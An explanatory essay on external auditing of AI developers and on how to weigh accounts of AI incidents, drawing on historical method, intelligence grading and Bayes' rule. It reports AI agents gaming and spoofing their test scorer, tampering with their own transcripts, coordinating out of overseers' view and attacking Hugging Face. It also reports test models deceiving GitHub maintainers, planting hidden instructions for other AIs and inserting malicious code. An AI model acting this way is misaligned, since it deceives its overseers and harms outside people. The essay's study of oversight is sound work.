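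Mowshowitz calls the assessors good choices but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman pledged. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire had at least some wish to stay independent.

Access during training has an advantage over testing a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before any release, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo was seeking this kind of work at the time, but the warning signs in OpenAI's training runs in May support its argument. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models would cover the unreleased prototype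 that carried out most of the attack.

Under the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, six developers and suppliers, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). So far, the plan is for each company to hire its own auditor, the same practice that produced false passes in Gujarat. The signatories could reduce this problem by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors.

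### The case for redaction

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious users and that some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Investigators can see this material and publish reasoned conclusions, so the public learns more than it would if the company kept outsiders away. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the negotiations said that developers also feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. A leaked method could itself be a safety problem if it helped every competitor build more powerful models faster.

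Information about danger is often also a trade secret. For example, how much AI speeds up a company's research matters to rivals and to anyone worried about losing control of the process. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, weeks after both had promised evaluators editorial independence.

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under the new arrangement, Anthropic let the investigators publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and the reason for them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February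 to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, had stated that the developers made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. NPR reported that METR's work at Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. An investigator can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion under these terms, but readers cannot check it, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

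Transluce's agreement contains a partial remedy. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so somebody outside the company's management can see what the public cannot. A regulator or a second investigator would be a better recipient, however, because the foundation is part of OpenAI's structure. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge what is missing.

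### The case against relying on invitations

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that announced Anthropic's plan, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot remove them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it investigates. Strong social ties to a client's employees might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared office that hosts some of those employees.

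Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that friendship has not made it uncritical. The point about authority still holds even if METR has not been too lenient, because Anthropic invited METR and can presumably decline to invite it again. The public would then lose the information without Anthropic breaking any law. Relying on invitations also affects which companies get examined, because a developer with something serious to hide can choose not to invite anyone.

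Government testers depend less on a company's goodwill for their income. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models tried to compromise real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the institute documented 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to trick the people who maintain software there. They also sent deceptive emails, planted hidden instructions for other AI systems and tried to insert malicious code into a project.

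The institute warned against counting the 19 actions as separate cases, because they came from a few connected behaviours. The figures also do not show that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than its rival, because they give no rate per test. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, switched off some of their safeguards and not told them to stay offline. It said it was unsure when the models understood that they were acting in the real world.

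This account deserves more trust than most because the institute was describing harm from its own tests, including choices that made it look careless. It published within weeks, worked with GitHub to remove what the models had left behind, and notified the users the models had contacted. None of the AI reporting laws and bills in the table clearly required this, because their mandatory duties apply to companies that develop or provide AI systems, and the institute only tests such systems.

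## How to weigh an account of an AI incident

Few accounts of AI incidents are as easy to trust as the UK AI Security Institute's report on its own tests, because whoever had the best view of an event usually has money or a reputation to protect. Historians, intelligence services and courts have long relied on witnesses like that, and their methods suggest seven steps for readers:

1. Trace the claim to its first source.
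2. Count independent observations and ignore repetitions.
3. Ask what the source could observe.
4. Ask which way the source's interest runs.
5. Separate what the source observed from how it interpreted it.
6. Look for later corrections.
7. Write down what is still unknown.

The first step, tracing a claim to its source, is sometimes enough to judge it. The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks traces back to a single paper with little evidence for it.

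### Back to the first source

Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), a French handbook, treats anyone who repeats a statement as a mere go-between. The reader traces the statement back through the go-betweens to the person who first made it, then asks whether that person was an accurate observer. The original claim is often more modest than the retellings. In 2025, for example, a South African broadcaster announced that AI ransomware had arrived, citing a company that knew of no real attack using it.

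Each retelling of an incident can lose information. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosopher's critique of how intelligence services judge informants, defines reliability as the share of the original information that survives a retelling. The reliabilities of successive retellings therefore multiply. If an informant preserves 50% of what happened and a go-between preserves 90% of what the informant said, the reader gets 45%. Nobody can measure these percentages for a news story, but the multiplication explains why a careful reporter cannot make up for an unreliable source.

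A single retelling can introduce an error. A day after the outside investigators published their report on the Hugging Face break-in, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack took place "over a six-day period", but it lasted from 11 to 13 July. Six days is roughly the period for which the investigators had studied the agents' message board.

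Sometimes an account rests on a single source that nobody else can confirm. Langlois and Seignobos advise historians to name that source in the sentence ("Thucydides states") and to assert nothing more. They also noticed that people trust the history of poorly documented periods most, because no second account exists to contradict the first. By the same logic, an attack that only one company has described can seem better established than the break-in at Hugging Face, where several accounts conflict.

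### How repetition creates authority

Langlois and Seignobos point out that if a hundred authors copy one observation, there is still only one observation. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) measured what can happen when researchers forget this.

Greenberg, a neurologist, studied the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed this belief and 675 citations supporting their statements about it. Four papers with original data had become authorities for the belief. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data.

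Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients, of whom 28 had no affected muscle fibres and seven had five or fewer, although a typical sample contains thousands. Nobody refuted the six papers, but they received only 6% of the 214 citations to the original data. The four supportive papers received the other 94%.

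Review articles then multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted "citation paths", the chains of citations that link one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, but the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. One review, which contained no data on the question, was on 63% of all the paths.

Claims became more certain as papers cited one another. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as stating that the deposits come first. Another study found the protein in only two of five patients, and in few of their fibres. Three papers cited that study as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths.

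Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and a widely cited claim may well have good data behind it. The percentages also come from one question in one small field. But the same thing can happen wherever writers cite a summary instead of the data, as people who quote yearly totals of AI incidents usually do.

### Which sources are independent

Tucker calls two sources independent if no information has passed between them. Independent sources can establish a fact even when neither is reliable. Suppose two people who barely remember a seven-digit code each guess it and give the same number. The chance of a coincidence is one in ten million, so the number is almost certainly right, unless both gave a familiar number, such as a taxi firm's. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because two people who guess will agree half the time.

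Word-for-word agreement between accounts of an incident should make a reader suspicious. According to Langlois and Seignobos, two real observers never describe an event with the same details in the same order, so accounts that match completely must come from a common source. Accounts that differ in most respects but agree on a few points are better evidence for those points.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had logs of the July break-in, so they count as two sources that it happened. OpenAI, the outside investigators and CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI engaged to validate its understanding, count as only one source on what happened inside the test, because all three presumably relied on OpenAI's records.

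Sources can also agree because they want the same thing. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most of the general testimony that the country had weapons of mass destruction came from the Iraqi opposition. Tucker argues that they would probably have said this with or without a common source, because they all wanted the government overthrown. Likewise, five security vendors that predict a wave of AI attacks may never have spoken to one another, but each would gain if customers believed the prediction.

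### Grading the source and the information separately

Since the 1940s, Western intelligence services have used the Admiralty Code, which gives every report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
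| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

The two grades stop a reader from believing an unlikely claim just because a good source reported it, or dismissing a well-supported one just because its source is disreputable. In practice, officers reportedly grade most sources B2, which sounds favourable but commits them to little. Tucker also objects that the code never combines the two grades into a judgement of how likely the claim is.

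A source's record of accuracy can also mislead. A hostile intelligence service may feed analysts many true but trivial reports so that they will believe one important lie. A similar problem can arise with a far less devious AI developer, because twenty accurate reports of minor incidents are weak evidence that a company will be candid about a major one.

It is safer to judge a source's reliability separately for each kind of claim. In July, Hugging Face deserved a lot of trust on what the intruder did to its servers, but much less on who the intruder was.

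Statistics need special care because nobody observes a total directly. Langlois and Seignobos recommend asking whether the author had enough data to calculate the total and handled the data competently. The number of dead in an old battle, for example, may be a guess or a sum of smaller guesses.

A detailed account still needs a second source. German intelligence had an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who described in detail mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist. Tucker explains that the details should have made analysts more doubtful, because the story of the mobile laboratories was less probable than the simpler claim that Iraq had some such weapons. American and German officials found the details convincing. A precise figure such as 80.83% can likewise make a ransomware study more convincing to readers.

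### Interests and admissions

Langlois and Seignobos think one should judge a source's motives by asking what the source believed it had to gain and which group it was working for. People tend to ask instead what they would gain in the source's place. Langlois and Seignobos include vanity, loyalty and the wish to please an audience among the possible motives, as well as practical advantage. They also warn that official forms encourage small falsehoods, because someone who has to fill in every box will describe an irregular event as if it had followed the rules. That is a reason to check minor details in compulsory incident reports, such as the hour at which staff first noticed a problem.

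A statement against interest is more credible because it can hurt the person who makes it. American courts allow such statements as an exception to the rule against hearsay, but the U.S. Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rented car. He admitted knowing about the drugs and said they belonged to a man named Williamson. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth," and the court held that Harris's admission made only its self-damaging parts more credible.

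Readers can divide a company's admission in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in May, which is easy to believe because it made the company look bad. OpenAI also said that the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood the message board. That may also be true, but it excuses those leaders, and the admission doesn't make it more credible.

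In a separate opinion, Justice Ginsburg doubted even the parts of Harris's story that incriminated him. He had been caught with the drugs in the car, so admitting that he knew about them did him little further harm and let him present someone else as the main offender. An AI company is in a similar position when it confirms an incident that a newspaper has already exposed.

A recent amendment to *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires courts in criminal cases to consider any evidence that supports or undermines a hearsay statement. The note to the rule also mentions the speaker's likely motives and whether the statement was spontaneous. For an AI incident, that means asking who else could already prove what the company admitted, and whether anything outside the company's account confirms the rest.

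### Observations, corrections and gaps

Wijk and colleagues' report on the Hugging Face attack is useful practice for the fifth step because its observations and inferences are easy to tell apart. One observation, from a transcript, is that an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL" and the screen showed "SPOOFTEST". That agents were testing ways to fool an automated scorer is an inference, though a good one, since they wrote about doing so. One of the investigators later went further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The investigator labels this as a personal opinion, and a reader could accept every finding in the report and still disagree with it.

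Even a count can depend heavily on interpretation. Wijk and colleagues reported that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%.

They also corrected an early mistake. At first they took the word "PHASEONE", which appears throughout the agents' messages, for a stage in a joint project. On their third visit to OpenAI they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A report written after the first visit would have left out one of the main coordinators.

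A reader can look for corrections by checking the original page for an update, then searching for replies by the people or companies it mentions. Langlois and Seignobos warn against resolving any remaining conflict between two accounts by choosing a midpoint. They point out that when one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer is not four and a half. The accounts may also describe different things, as Amazon's and the Financial Times' explanations of the 2025 outage did.

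It helps to note who could fill each gap in an account, because a gap that a company could easily fill deserves more suspicion than one that nobody can explain. Wijk and colleagues could not explain why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. But OpenAI must know exactly what instructions it gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company's technical report left out those instructions and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about them, although the outside investigators' remit did cover them.

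### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a claim should change a reader's mind. It compares how likely the source would be to make the claim if it were true with how likely the source would be to make it anyway:

belief after = (prior × chance of the claim if true) ÷ [(prior × chance if true) + ((1 − prior) × chance if false)]

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain gang uses AI (the prior), and a security vendor then says that it does. The vendor would say so 90% of the time if the gang used AI and 30% of the time if it didn't. The reader's estimate should rise to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%.

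Now suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's staff ignored an alarm, and the developer then admits that they did. Companies often keep such failures quiet, so the developer might admit this one only 50% of the time if it happened. If it didn't happen, the developer would rarely claim that it did, perhaps 2% of the time. The reader's estimate should rise to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 86%.

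| What the reader hears | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief afterwards, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-serving claim | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| The same claim from a second, independent source | 90% | 30% | 69% |
| An admission against interest | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| Ten articles that copy either one | No new information | No new information | No change |

The copies of the vendor's claim add no evidence because the editors would have printed them whether or not it was true. Somebody who mistook ten copies for ten more independent reports would end up over 99.99% certain that the claim was true. An article does add evidence if the reporter checked the claim, for example by asking a victim for its logs.

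The result also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A reader who started at 5% would reach only about 14% after the vendor's claim and 57% after the admission. Two people can therefore follow the same steps and still disagree, though the admission should move both their estimates much further than the vendor's claim does.

### Four claims, graded

| Claim | Background | Grade | Wording at its proper strength |
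|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | A 2025 paper counted every attack by gangs it classed as AI users | D5 | "A 2025 paper put the share at 80%, but its evidence did not support this. The true share is unknown." |
| Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign | Anthropic's estimate for a group it called GTG-1002 | C3 | "Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Outsiders cannot check the figure." |
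| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored | Outside investigators studied the agents' written reasoning | B2 | "Investigators using OpenAI's records concluded that this was probably the main motive, though some agents were looking for solutions." |
| AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 | A count of entries in a database compiled from news | B6 | "The AI Incident Database recorded 50% more incidents each year. How much of the rise reflects more harm is unknown." |

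These grades are judgements, and another careful reader might give Anthropic a B. Anthropic could see the attackers' conversations with Claude but never explained how it measured the work. The ransomware paper gets a D for basic counting errors and a 5 because specialists who tracked the gangs contradicted it.

The incident count gets a 6 as a statement about harm in the world, because the number of entries also depends on how much attention journalists pay to AI. It would get a 1 if it were taken only as the number of entries in the database, since anyone can count them.

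The claim about the agents' motive lost its qualifications within a day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. METR and Redwood Research, the organisations behind the report, then told Fortune that this was "the main reason". Forlini wrote in the resulting article that the agents "weren't attacking the site to uncover the cyber exam's answers", although some of them apparently had that motive. The word "probably" in the table restores the qualification.

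### Where the procedure can fail

The fourth step depends on guesses about motive, and an apparent admission can be a boast. Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Charles IX of France, who claimed to have organised the massacre of Protestants on St Bartholomew's Day in 1572. Historians who took this for a confession believed him, but Langlois and Seignobos think he was falsely claiming credit.

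AI developers can also use an admission to boast. In the same post that acknowledged the overlooked message board, OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. A company that gains from such an admission might make it even when it is false. Raising the chance of a false admission from 2% to 20% in the earlier example lowers the reader's final belief from 86% to 38%, which is below the figure for the self-serving claim. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the admission reflects badly on the company or only makes the model sound formidable. A company would gain little, for example, by falsely admitting that its staff saw the alarm and let the test continue.

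A reader can also be too suspicious. Developers, victims and security vendors have most of the logs, so anyone who ignored all interested parties would learn little. In the example, even the self-serving claim more than doubled the reader's belief. Langlois and Seignobos reject a statement outright only if its author could not have had any information about the matter. By that standard, Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 deserves more weight than the opinion of a neutral commentator who has seen none of the records.

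People may also apply the steps only to claims they dislike. Tucker mentions that Israeli intelligence ignored informants who warned of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973, because analysts preferred their existing view. A reader who is sure that AI companies exaggerate can make the same mistake by demanding logs and independent witnesses for every report of danger while accepting any debunking without checking it. Writing down the prior before looking at the evidence makes this harder.

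### Sources that do not sell AI

Safety groups, academics and critics mostly have no AI product to protect, but they need funding and attention. Greenberg's study suggests that these needs can be enough to distort a record, since the authors he studied were mainly academics. He also asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded grant proposals related to the belief about amyloid, and received nine. Eight of the nine cited the evidence selectively or presented claims as established when their sources had not established them. The nine seemed to be the most relevant proposals, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Greenberg points out that funding agencies want a strong hypothesis based on the existing literature and that negative results are hard to publish, so researchers have reasons to repeat the accepted view. He also held grants from the same agency and worked under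 the same pressures.

Academics who study AI presumably find it easier to publish an experiment in which a model misbehaves than one in which nothing happens. Safety groups have a similar incentive, because alarming incidents make their work seem more urgent to donors and governments. METR shares that incentive but also has a reason to avoid antagonizing AI companies, because it needs them to keep giving it access.

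Campaigning material can drop qualifications, as headlines do. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the break-in to general readers, states in large type that three agents considered warning humans and "0 did". Its notes cite quotations from three agents that considered a warning and a search by METR that found no attempt to give one. The investigators relied on AI tools to search the transcripts, so three is a minimum and zero means only that they found none. The site's one-line description also says that the agents "committed a felony", while its main text says only that their actions would have been felonies if they were human.

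Statements against interest from these sources also deserve extra weight, once the reader has identified what each source would prefer to find. METR concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models had been low, and this conclusion deserves extra weight because a group that exists to assess such risks gains little from reporting a small one. The same is true when a critic supports a company's warning, as David Sacks did over Mythos.
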